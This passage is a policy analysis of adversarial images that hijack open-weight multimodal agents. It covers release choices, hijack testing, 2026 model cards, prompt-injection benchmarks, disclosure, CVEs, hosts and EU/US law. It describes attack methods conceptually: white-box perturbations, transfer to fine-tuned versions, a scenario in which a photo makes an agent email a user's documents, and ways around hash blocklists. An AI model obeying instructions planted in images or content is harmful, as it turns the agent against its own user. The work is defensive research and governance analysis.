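Meta used several kinds of release in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that when Muse Spark launched in April, few people could use it outside Meta's own products, although anyone could download the company's earlier models. In October Meta published the weights of a later version, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

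The table compares four options by their effect on the chain from posting an image to harming someone, and by what they cost.

| Option | Effect on the chain | Research | Privacy and local control | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed | Attackers lose their exact copy and must rely on transfer or queries | Outsiders can't study the model's internals | Images go to a provider, who can also cut off access | Other companies can't build on the model |
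| Offer access in stages | No lasting effect, but testers may find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them | Selected researchers start early and the rest wait | Users wait | Selected partners get a head start |
| Release only the language part | The model can't read the image | Outsiders can't study the image part | Text stays private, but images need another model | Others must add their own encoder |
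| Release everything, with tests and safeguards | The image works less often, and a fooled model can do less | Full access | Full control | Small developers may struggle to pay for the tests |

Keeping a model closed doesn't stop every attack. Misperception images and faint written commands work on closed models, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports more cases where images made on stand-in models fooled leading models. The paper cautions that its success rates don't show that every untested model is equally vulnerable. People who must keep their images on their own premises, like the clinic, can't switch to a closed model, so they will run another open-weight model, which may be easier to hijack.

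Releasing a model without its vision encoder is technically simple. Meta publishes a compressed edition of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on home computers, with the encoder in a separate file. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page lists 16.8 gigabytes for the smaller language file and 1.4 for the encoder. Without the encoder, the model reads only text, so no altered image can reach it. But if Meta had withheld the encoder, the model would have been unable to read the screenshots, charts and scanned documents that agents often need. Other people could also attach a public encoder, as the makers of LLaVA did with CLIP, and might test the result less carefully than Meta would.

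### Staged release

Casper and colleagues describe intermediate steps, such as a trial with a small group, that let a developer watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so it is describing its own practice.

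Z.AI's stated reason was that people might use the model dangerously, and Casper and colleagues also write mostly about deliberate tampering and misuse. A trial designed to catch misuse could easily miss hijacks, because testers using a hosted service can't calculate gradients. To find hijacks, the developer would have to give at least some testers the weights. Tse and colleagues already recommend full access for auditors, but their reason is that outsiders may later alter the model.

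A hosted stage could still help indirectly. If customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, the developer learns what kinds of data they use and which parts of the model they change. It can then build typical fine-tuned versions and check whether adversarial images carry over to them before releasing the weights.

Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model, so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's servers. An attacker would then lack part of the calculation needed for a gradient. But attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is for large ones. A developer might want to hold back the vision encoder, but that is a small portion, only about 6 percent of Muse Glimmer. Users would also have to send data to the server with every request, so the model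 could no longer run offline. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that people can run but not read. Existing software for this can handle tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Glimmer has hundreds of times more.

### What a hijack test would measure

A useful test would begin with a white-box attack on the exact file that the public will download, because the version a developer tests may differ from the one it releases. Fortune notes that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise some of its benchmark scores, while the public version did worse.

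The tester should report how often attacks succeed at several perturbation budgets, which limit how much each pixel can change. A developer who tested LLaVA only with changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 would have declared it safe, although Bailey and colleagues succeeded 94 percent of the time with changes of up to 4. The tester should also try more than one method of searching for adversarial inputs, because Wang and colleagues found that the usual method failed on LLaVA while a better one worked.

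An average success rate can mislead too, since an attacker publishes only the images that work. If 2 percent of an attacker's images succeed, independently of one another, then at least one in a batch of 100 will succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

A developer has to test attacks on many pictures before their failure is good evidence that a model is robust. If the attacks on 40 pictures all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 pictures without a single successful attack.

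Next, the tester should try the successful images on typical fine-tuned versions, including one with only the language model retrained, one with every part retrained, one with an adapter and one compressed to 4 bits. Some of the images should be designed to survive fine-tuning, because testing with only ordinary images would have made versions of Qwen2-VL with a retrained encoder look safe.

The last part of the test would put the model inside an agent with the tools, instructions and settings that the developer recommends. Omitting even one setting can make the agent look much safer than it is. For example, Meta recommends running Muse Glimmer at a temperature of 1, which cut the attack's success to about 59 percent in the earlier example of 52 tokens at 99 percent each. But Meta also recommends a common cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent.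 With that cutoff, a token at 99 percent is the only candidate left, so the model would write the whole program every time.

Muse Glimmer also writes out its reasoning before every answer, and users can't turn this off. An attacker's image would have to keep its effect through text that the attacker can't predict. Only a test on the complete agent would show whether this makes exact commands harder to force or whether the image steers the reasoning as well.

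The tester should count harmful actions as well as harmful text. The tester should also record how often the agent still finishes its ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything can't be hijacked but isn't useful either.

The developer needs to keep a detailed record so that others can repeat the test. *One Attack to Fool Them All* lists the pairs of source and target pictures, the random seeds, the model version, the settings and the raw answers. Publishing the images that worked would help attackers, so a developer could publish the success rates and share the images only with auditors.

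### What four releases in 2026 reported

Four multimodal releases from the second half of 2026 give some idea of current practice.

| Release | Published tests closest to hijacking | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, July | Harmful requests with images and audio, and misuse of agents | Whether a stranger's image can turn the model against its user |
| Muse Glimmer, August | Prompt injection against an agent | White-box images, and transfer to fine-tuned versions |
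| Apertus 1.5, October | Jailbreaks that use images | Whether the same images would affect a user who asks for nothing harmful |
| Muse Spark Open, October | The announcement mentions "strong safeguards" but names no hijack test | Which attacks those safeguards can withstand |

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that developed Inkling, describes unusually broad testing of the model in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own tests paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous scientific and hacking skills, and loss of control. The company also fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become. In almost all of these tests, the danger comes from the user or the model itself. None of the four outside organisations was assigned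 to find an image that attacks the user.

Muse Glimmer's card comes closest, with results on a version of AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeded 28.4 percent of the time on Muse Glimmer, 25.6 percent on Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3 percent on Qwen3.6-27B. The agents stayed useful, with scores between 90.8 and 94.2. Meta deserves credit for publishing a figure on which a competitor did better, but the test doesn't cover altered photographs. According to the copy of the card on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, Meta also trained the model on examples of resisting prompt injection. That copy reports no white-box image attack and no test on fine-tuned versions.

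Hosted models seem to get more testing for prompt injection. Muse Spark 1.1 was available only as a hosted model, and the contents list of Meta's evaluation report for it has three entries under prompt injection, including one for attacks by the outside firm Gray Swan. Muse Glimmer's model card gives only one figure for prompt injection.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with related images. The attacks succeeded 38.0 percent of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model and 28.5 percent on the 70-billion-parameter model. Among similar-sized models, the success rate ranged from 18.0 percent for Gemma4-12B to 52.1 percent for EuroVLM-9B. The benchmark measures how well a model refuses harmful requests that come with a picture, so it gives little indication of what the model does when an ordinary user asks about a holiday photo that someone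 else has altered.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two linked Mac Studio computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it operating a video-editing program from start to finish, looking through the footage frame by frame. Such an agent processes many images that nobody checks individually. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open, and promised a full evaluation report after the release. Hijack test results should come before the release, while they can still influence it.

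Four releases are a small sample, and developers may run tests they don't publish, but the same gap appears in guidance for developers. Tse and colleagues list adversarial vulnerabilities among the flaws that can spread from a shared base model, but their advice on testing before release deals mainly with tampering and dangerous capabilities. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller card, including whether the developer repeated safety tests after steps such as distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Muse Glimmer, for example, is a distilled version of Muse Spark. Developers could easily add a line for hijacks to such a card.

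### Safeguards in the standard download

A hardened encoder is the protection that depends most on the developer, because few local operators can afford the retraining that the strongest hardened encoders require. Hardening makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer could publish both a hardened and a standard version, and recommend the hardened one for agents that process images from untrusted sources.

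Meta describes Muse Glimmer's encoder as frozen, and fine-tuned versions that keep it frozen will inherit its strengths and weaknesses. A developer who plans to ship a frozen encoder therefore has more reason than most to harden it before release.

Software with safe defaults can limit the damage when the encoder fails. Meta recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions, but leaves that to whoever deploys the model. The Hugging Face page for Muse Glimmer offers ready-made commands for connecting the model to OpenClaw, a program that runs agents, and one of them includes an option called "accept-risk". Someone who copies that command apparently accepts a warning without reading it. It would be safer if the command turned confirmations on and required an extra step to turn them off.

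A developer can also release the weights with a guard model that checks inputs or outputs. Tse and colleagues point out that even a guard users can disable prevents accidents and gives other developers something to build on. Meta tested Muse Glimmer for common uses with filters on its inputs and outputs, but the model card lists no guard model among the released files. Some of the safety results may therefore come from a better-protected system than the one people download.

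Finally, a developer can set up a signed update channel before release. The developer signs each file with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature with a matching public key, so an attacker can't substitute a file with a backdoor. Updates could be fairly small. Replacing only Muse Glimmer's encoder would take a 1.4-gigabyte download, about 8 percent of the compressed model, if the new encoder still worked with the old language part.

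A correction may reach users only as a note on a web page. Earlier compressed copies of Muse Glimmer contained a faulty template for formatting the conversation, and Meta has a notice on its page telling anyone who downloaded one to download it again. People who never return to the page won't find out. Automatic updates would reach more of them, but would also give the developer some control over software that people chose partly to avoid that control. A reasonable compromise is for the program to announce an update and let the user decide whether to install it.

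These measures work best together. In the earlier estimate with invented numbers, one posted image led to 90 harmful actions. If a hardened encoder made the image fail in half of those cases, and safer defaults halved the share of models able to act, about 23 harmful actions would remain.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is how much a release would raise or lower a risk compared with what people could already use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that openness should be judged this way. Thinking Machines Lab applied the idea to Inkling and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

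*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the difficulty of defending against it, and the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for misuse, and found too little research to determine the marginal risk in areas such as cyberattacks. The method also suits hijacking, but the evidence of added risk is again weak, because studies of hijacks measure how often an attack works on a model, not what its users would otherwise have run.

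A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose images hijack 20 in every million users of older open-weight models, 2 in every million users of hosted models, and 10 in every million users of a new open-weight model. If the developer withholds the new model and a share s of its would-be users choose a hosted one instead, while the rest stay with older open models, the rate among them will be

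20 − 18s per million.

With s at 20 percent, the rate is 16.4, so releasing the new model would reduce hijacks. With s at 80 percent, the rate is 5.6, so releasing it would increase them. The two choices give the same rate when about 56 percent would go to a hosted service. These numbers are invented, and they leave out people who would start running local agents only because the new model is so good. Those people would add to the total number of hijacks even if the model were more robust than its predecessors.

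People who worry about open release stress that it is permanent. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications rest on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. They also warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total would rise by 63 percent, although each increase looked minor. Comparing a new model with existing ones is also too lenient when every open-weight model is easy to hijack, because another such model adds little risk by this measure and no developer has a reason to fix the problem first.

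Supporters of open release reply that outsiders find and repair flaws. Most of what researchers know about image hijacks comes from attacks on open-weight models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue that the strongest built-in defences against prompt injection were proprietary, and that researchers need open models to develop attacks and defences together. They released Meta SecAlign, an open text model with such a defence. An organisation with the weights can also retrain a model without waiting for the developer, although most users can't do this.

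Attacks on closed models can be used to argue for or against releasing weights. They weaken the case for secrecy, because a closed model's users aren't safe either. But many of these attacks start with images built using public encoders, so open weights can endanger people who never download them. Withholding one more encoder would do little about that now, because CLIP and similar encoders are already public. Withholding an encoder much closer to those inside leading closed models could make a larger difference.

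### Could hijacking alone justify withholding weights?

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model for agents that control people's computers. In its own test, a single faint image makes the agent run a program of the attacker's choice nearly every time, on unfamiliar screens and on most fine-tuned versions. The developer expects millions of downloads and has no way to reach those users afterwards. Publishing the model would give every attacker a working target, and the people harmed would mostly be users who had done nothing wrong. Waiting two months for a better encoder would do little harm by comparison. This is the best argument for withholding the weights, and it seems convincing given such a test result.

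The best argument for releasing the weights is that a hijack succeeds only if the victim's software acts on the model's output. Ordinary limits on what an agent may do can stop the theft or the malicious program, even if the image completely fools the model. Attackers can already write commands in plain text, and there is no publicly confirmed case of an invisibly altered image hijacking anyone outside research. Withholding the weights would also deprive hospitals, researchers and people without reliable internet access of a useful model, and would leave many of them with older models that may be just as vulnerable.

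Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. A bad test result is a good reason to delay a release, or to publish the language part first, because the developer can fix the encoder and the defaults. It is a much weaker reason to keep a model closed permanently. Fear of misuse is different, because better defaults don't make a dangerous capability less dangerous. Hijacking alone would justify permanent secrecy only if the attack still worked after every practical repair, permission limits could not contain the damage, and most potential users had a safer model available.

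Existing rules for release decisions would probably not block even a model that failed a hijack test on every picture. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, so a model that stayed clear of those dangers could still qualify for full release.

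## Disclosure, updates and legal responsibility after release

Suppose a university researcher is testing a popular open-weight model that reads images. The researcher alters a photograph of a beach so that any agent running the model emails the user's recent documents to a stranger. The photograph also works on 14 of the 20 public fine-tuned versions the researcher tries. As far as anyone knows, no criminal has found the attack yet.

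Handling a newly found flaw in ordinary software is mostly routine. The researcher reports the bug to the company that wrote the code, the company corrects the faulty lines, and the flaw gets a public number. Other companies that use the code can search for the number and install the corrected version. The beach photograph exploits a weakness spread over billions of parameters, so there is no line to correct, and the later steps are harder too.

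### Whom to tell

When someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer of the base model needs to know about it, as do the makers of the fine-tuned versions, the companies whose agent programs run the model, and the site that hosts the files. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each accepts reports only about its owner's systems. The other eight, run by security organisations, incident databases and others, accept reports about any system. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

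Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed for reporting flaws. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. The survey doesn't cover reporting channels at Alibaba, Mistral or Moonshot AI, whose models many local users run.

The team built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many recipients. It has six required questions. When a reporter names the affected model, the software adds the relevant developers, security teams and databases as recipients. However, the team left the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work, so the researcher with the beach photograph would still have to track down the makers of the 14 versions and of any untested ones.

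A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University could help with this. It passes reports of software flaws to all the companies affected and has begun to accept reports of AI flaws. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a voluntary playbook for companies that want to share details of AI security threats, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

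*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a long struggle in the United States to protect well-meaning security researchers from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers who attack a downloaded model on their own machine run much less legal risk than those who test hosted services, because they don't enter anyone else's computer.

### Whether the flaw gets a number

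The public number is usually an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Security scanners use these identifiers to check whether a computer has software with a known flaw. The weakness that the beach photograph exploits would probably not get a CVE identifier.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against assigning CVEs to models. The company accepts that invisible changes to an image can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But it argues that the model is still applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect the input or limit its effects. It also argues that a CVE should help people find and fix a specific weakness, whereas one for adversarial inputs would only repeat that all models are open to known kinds of attack. NVIDIA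 makes an exception only for models deliberately poisoned during training, because people can look for the particular file affected.

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and asks people to report it elsewhere. In October 2025 a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 670 of them (0.52 percent) concerned adversarial attacks on AI, and twice as many concerned ordinary flaws in the surrounding software.

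NVIDIA's argument works well for the agent program. A program that lets a model email private documents to a stranger without asking has a flaw that a programmer can correct, and a CVE would tell users to update. The argument works less well for the base model. Some encoders resist attacks that defeat others completely, so some models are easier to hijack than others. A CVE number could also help when there is no fix, because the makers of fine-tuned versions could search for it. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in who is blamed.

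Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* takes the opposite side and calls for closing the gap between the CVE system and efforts to catalogue AI risks. The company sells security products, so it has an interest too. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) had already worked through what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers.

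It would be more practical to give a CVE number to each encoder version that fails a standard test than to each malicious image. The entry would include the success rate and perturbation budget. Numbering every image would be useless because an attacker can make as many as they like, and it would add to a growing backlog. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July described how AI-driven discovery is already raising the number of reports that people have to check.

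The flaw currently falls under a general category of weakness but has no identifier of its own. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* includes CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. CWE entries describe kinds of mistake rather than particular products, so a scanner can't use one to find an affected model. MITRE also notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses.

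### What would count as a fix

The developer could train the model on the beach photograph until the photograph no longer affects it, but the researcher could then probably make another image that does. A real fix would have to lower the success rate of new attacks, and the developer could report it only as a measurement, for example that 12 of 100 new images work on the corrected model, down from 90. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can still post the 12 images that work.

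The makers of fine-tuned versions would then have to repeat their own training on the corrected model. There may be a cheaper way for some of them. If θ_old is the original base model, θ_new the corrected one and θ_ft a fine-tuned version of the original, the maker could try

θ_new + (θ_ft − θ_old),

which adds the changes from fine-tuning to the corrected base. This is the same arithmetic that people use to merge models. It is likely to work only if the two base models are close to each other, and the maker would have to test the result for both quality and resistance to hijacks. It fails completely if the developer has changed the encoder's design, because the parameters no longer match up.

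The fastest protection is in the agent program, which could ask the user before emailing an unknown address. A programmer might add this check in a day, and it would also stop later adversarial images from sending such emails without the user's approval. A researcher who discovers an attack therefore has good reason to contact the makers of popular agent programs at the same time as the model's developer.

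### What model hosts can do

A hosting site like Hugging Face is in the best position to warn the makers of derived models, because it has their accounts and often a record of which base model they used. It could post a warning on the pages of the base model and every model derived from it, and email the people who uploaded the derived models. Programs that download models could show the same warning when someone next runs an affected one.

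It matters that the host contacts everyone directly. Suppose each maker has a 60 percent chance of passing a warning on to the people who built on their version. The maker of a version three steps from the base model then has a 0.6³, or about 22 percent, chance of receiving it. A notice from the host reaches the makers of all listed versions in one step.

A host such as Hugging Face can't reach versions of a flawed model whose makers never named the base model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that work out a model's ancestry from its parameters. Checking whether two models are related takes little compute, so the host could compare suspected relatives with the flawed base model. But mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. The existing methods also focus on models with a single parent and don't handle those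 merged from several.

Developers could add a watermark to a model's parameters so that others can recognise models derived from it. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, which are the changes local users make. They checked the documentation for models from ten leading open-weight developers and found no mention of any method for tracing where a model came from or where it went.

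The host has no access to private versions. A company that downloaded the base model without an account and fine-tuned it on its own servers will learn of the flaw only if someone there reads about it.

### What image platforms can do

Social networks and stock photo sites can act on the image instead of the model. The cheapest measure is to re-encode every upload, which many of them already do to save space, so nobody has to decide which images are malicious. But attackers can prepare for a site's usual compression by uploading trial images and downloading the results. Stock photo sites are also less free to re-encode, because customers pay for the original quality.

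A platform could also scan uploads by showing each image to several popular open-weight models and comparing their answers with the ones they give for a slightly blurred copy. This might catch the beach photograph if the test set-up included an email tool. It would usually miss an image made with Visual Memory Injection, which does nothing unusual until the user asks about the attacker's chosen topic. Most flagged images would be false alarms, so compressing them more heavily would be better than deleting them.

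Removal makes sense once someone has confirmed that an image is malicious. Many people may have reposted the file, and deleting all the copies protects anyone who has not yet seen it.

### Why a list of known images fails

Platforms often block known illegal pictures by keeping a list of their fingerprints. One type of fingerprint, the cryptographic hash, depends on every bit of the file. If an attacker changes a single colour value by one step, the fingerprint changes completely and the picture no longer matches the list.

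An attacker could send a different file to every victim by changing a few colour values in an adversarial image, and no list of earlier files would match any of them. There are about 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 values from an image with a million. Changing those 20 by one step each would hardly weaken a pattern spread over the other 999,980.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays almost the same when someone resizes a picture or changes it slightly. It would match all the varied copies, but it would also match the original, harmless photograph, because the attacker's changes are too small to affect the fingerprint much. The site would delete the photographer's own picture along with the attacker's versions. The attacker could then apply the same method to a photograph of a mountain, which looks nothing like the beach and so has an unrelated fingerprint.

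A list still helps against people who copy an attack without understanding it. It also helps with investigations, since two companies that find the same file in their logs can tell they have the same attacker.

### Whether to publish attack code and working images

Software researchers usually give a company a fixed period to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally allows 90 days. OpenAI's policy asks people not to publish a flaw until the company has a solution or a sufficient mitigation, but a company might never have either for a downloaded model.

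Schlarmann and Hein released the source code for Visual Memory Injection with their paper. Their impact statement gives safer deployment as the goal and does not mention any warning to the developers of the three models.

The main argument for publishing attack code is that people need it to test their own models. Someone with a private fine-tuned version has no other easy way to find out whether it has inherited the weakness. Researchers also need strong attacks to test their defences, and a vague description could leave them testing against something much weaker than an attacker would use.

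The argument for delaying disclosure is that publication helps attackers immediately, while defenders may need months to respond. Published code lowers the skill needed for an attack, and a finished image removes the need for skill because anyone can post it. Since nobody can recall the old model, a working image could stay dangerous for as long as people keep running that version.

Withholding code probably delays attackers less than it used to. Published papers contain the objective and most of the settings, and a good programmer, perhaps with the help of an AI coding model, can often use them to rebuild a method. Withholding a working image hinders defenders less than withholding code, because they can use the code to make their own image. It therefore seems reasonable to publish the method and success rates, release the code after a fixed delay, and give working images only to developers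 and auditors.

Delaying publication is useful only if people act during the delay. In the case of the beach photograph, 90 days would be enough for the makers of agent programs to add a confirmation step and for the host to prepare its warnings, but probably not for the developer to train a better encoder and the makers of all the fine-tuned versions to adopt it. The researcher should base the deadline on the steps that people can realistically complete, because a complete fix may never come.

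### The EU's AI Act

Several European laws apply in part to images that hijack models, though none deals with them specifically. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the models into their products about their capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

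Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts a developer from the duties to document a model and to inform companies that build on it if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. A licence that restricts who may use the model doesn't qualify. The exemption removes the duty to inform, which comes closest to requiring developers to warn those companies.

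The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must carry out adversarial testing, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the parameters times the training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, this gives

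6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴,

or about a sixth of the threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The strictest duties thus tend to cover the giant models that few people can run at home, and miss the small ones that many people do.

Most people who fine-tune a model have no duties under these rules. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing needed to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

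Article 15 of the Act does mention adversarial examples by name and requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against them. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents. These rules could cover a medical system like the one in the clinic example, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software, on the EU market. Most of its rules start in December 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure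 becomes available. It is unclear when that period would start if the developer of a hijacked model never finds a corrective measure.

The Act applies particularly to local software. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission's July 2026 guidance includes software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that they only access remotely. Someone who sells a downloadable agent therefore has reporting duties that the provider of a purely web-based one may not have. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are likely to follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

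Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a manufacturer must keep reporting after it stops supporting a product, and that a customer complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. The continuing duty to report would suit open-weight models well, since people keep using old versions for years.

The duty to report begins only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw against someone without permission, so the researcher's discovery would not trigger it. Developers may never receive that evidence, because local models send nothing back to them.

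It is also uncertain whether a file of weights is software under the Act, which defines software as computer code. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a weakness to adversarial images, and is much broader than NVIDIA's reading of the CVE rules. An agent program that contains the model is clearly software, so its maker's duty is more certain.

Free and open-source software falls under the Act only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned version for free has no duties. A company that gives away weights but earns money from related services might have some, depending on how closely the services are connected to the weights. Lighter rules apply to "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) confirms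 that stewards must report exploited flaws as far as they are involved in developing the product. According to the Act's recitals, merely hosting files on an open repository doesn't make a site a distributor, so Hugging Face would have no reporting duty for other people's models.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. National laws based on it must apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Models released earlier fall outside it, though a new agent program built on one can still be covered.

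The Directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A family may therefore have a claim if a hijacked agent deletes its photographs, but the Directive doesn't cover a company's deleted accounts. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as money lost on GameStop shares. A patient who takes four times the right dose could claim for the injury if a court finds that the product was defective.

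The manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because an attacker also contributed to the harm. It may also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control, but not when the user didn't install one. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was released. That would be difficult for adversarial images, which researchers have studied for more than ten years.

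Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that sells a product containing such a model is liable for defects in the whole product and can't pass the claim back to the volunteer who made the model.

Local operators also have duties. A clinic is responsible for the security of its records even though it didn't design the model. If the beach photograph makes the clinic's agent send out patients' records, the EU's data protection regulation normally requires the clinic to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

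### Rules in the United States

No general federal law requires a developer to report a weakness like this one or to warn people who have built on its model. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include advertising an agent as safe from malicious images while knowing it is not. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage a computer without permission by sending it a command or other information. An image that makes an agent destroy files fits that description much better than one that makes a chatbot recommend a phone.

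California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its definition of an incident centres on catastrophic harm, loss of control and stolen weights, so hijacking a model with an altered photograph would almost never qualify.

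Another California law, also in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. State courts decide most such claims, and they have not settled whether software, let alone a free file of weights, counts as a product. An American clinic that loses patients' records has a clearer duty, because federal health privacy rules give it at most 60 days to tell the patients.

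Platforms are mostly free to decide how to handle adversarial images that users upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from liability for what users post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to provide a way to report illegal content and can make them liable if they ignore a clear report, but it doesn't require them to search every upload for altered pixels.

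| Party in the worked case | Main duties in the EU | Main duties in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Obey computer-crime and fraud laws | Obey computer-crime and fraud laws |
| Developer of the free 8-billion-parameter base model | Copyright policy and training summary; possibly reports of active attacks | No duty to report this flaw |
| Hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned version | Usually none | Usually none |
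| Company that sells a downloadable agent | Report active attacks; compensate for some kinds of harm | Avoid deceptive claims; possible liability under state law |
| Model host | Handle reports of illegal content | Usually none |
| Image platform | Handle reports of illegal content | Usually none |
| Clinic that runs the agent | Protect patients' data and report breaches | Protect patients' data and report breaches |

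The largest gap is between the researcher's discovery and the first known attack, when no rule in the table clearly requires anyone to tell the makers of the 14 fine-tuned versions. After an attack, the company that sells the agent may have to warn its own users, but hobbyists and private companies further downstream still depend on someone choosing to warn them.

### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, governments and companies committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They recognised the value of sharing timely information, within and between the two groups, about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. They promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help.

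An attack using the beach photograph could count as a serious cyber incident if it affected enough people. The researcher's private discovery might count as an early sign, but under the text the signatories decide whether it does. The part about open weights covers people who remove a model's safeguards, so it again addresses misuse rather than users whose models a stranger has hijacked. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's machines.

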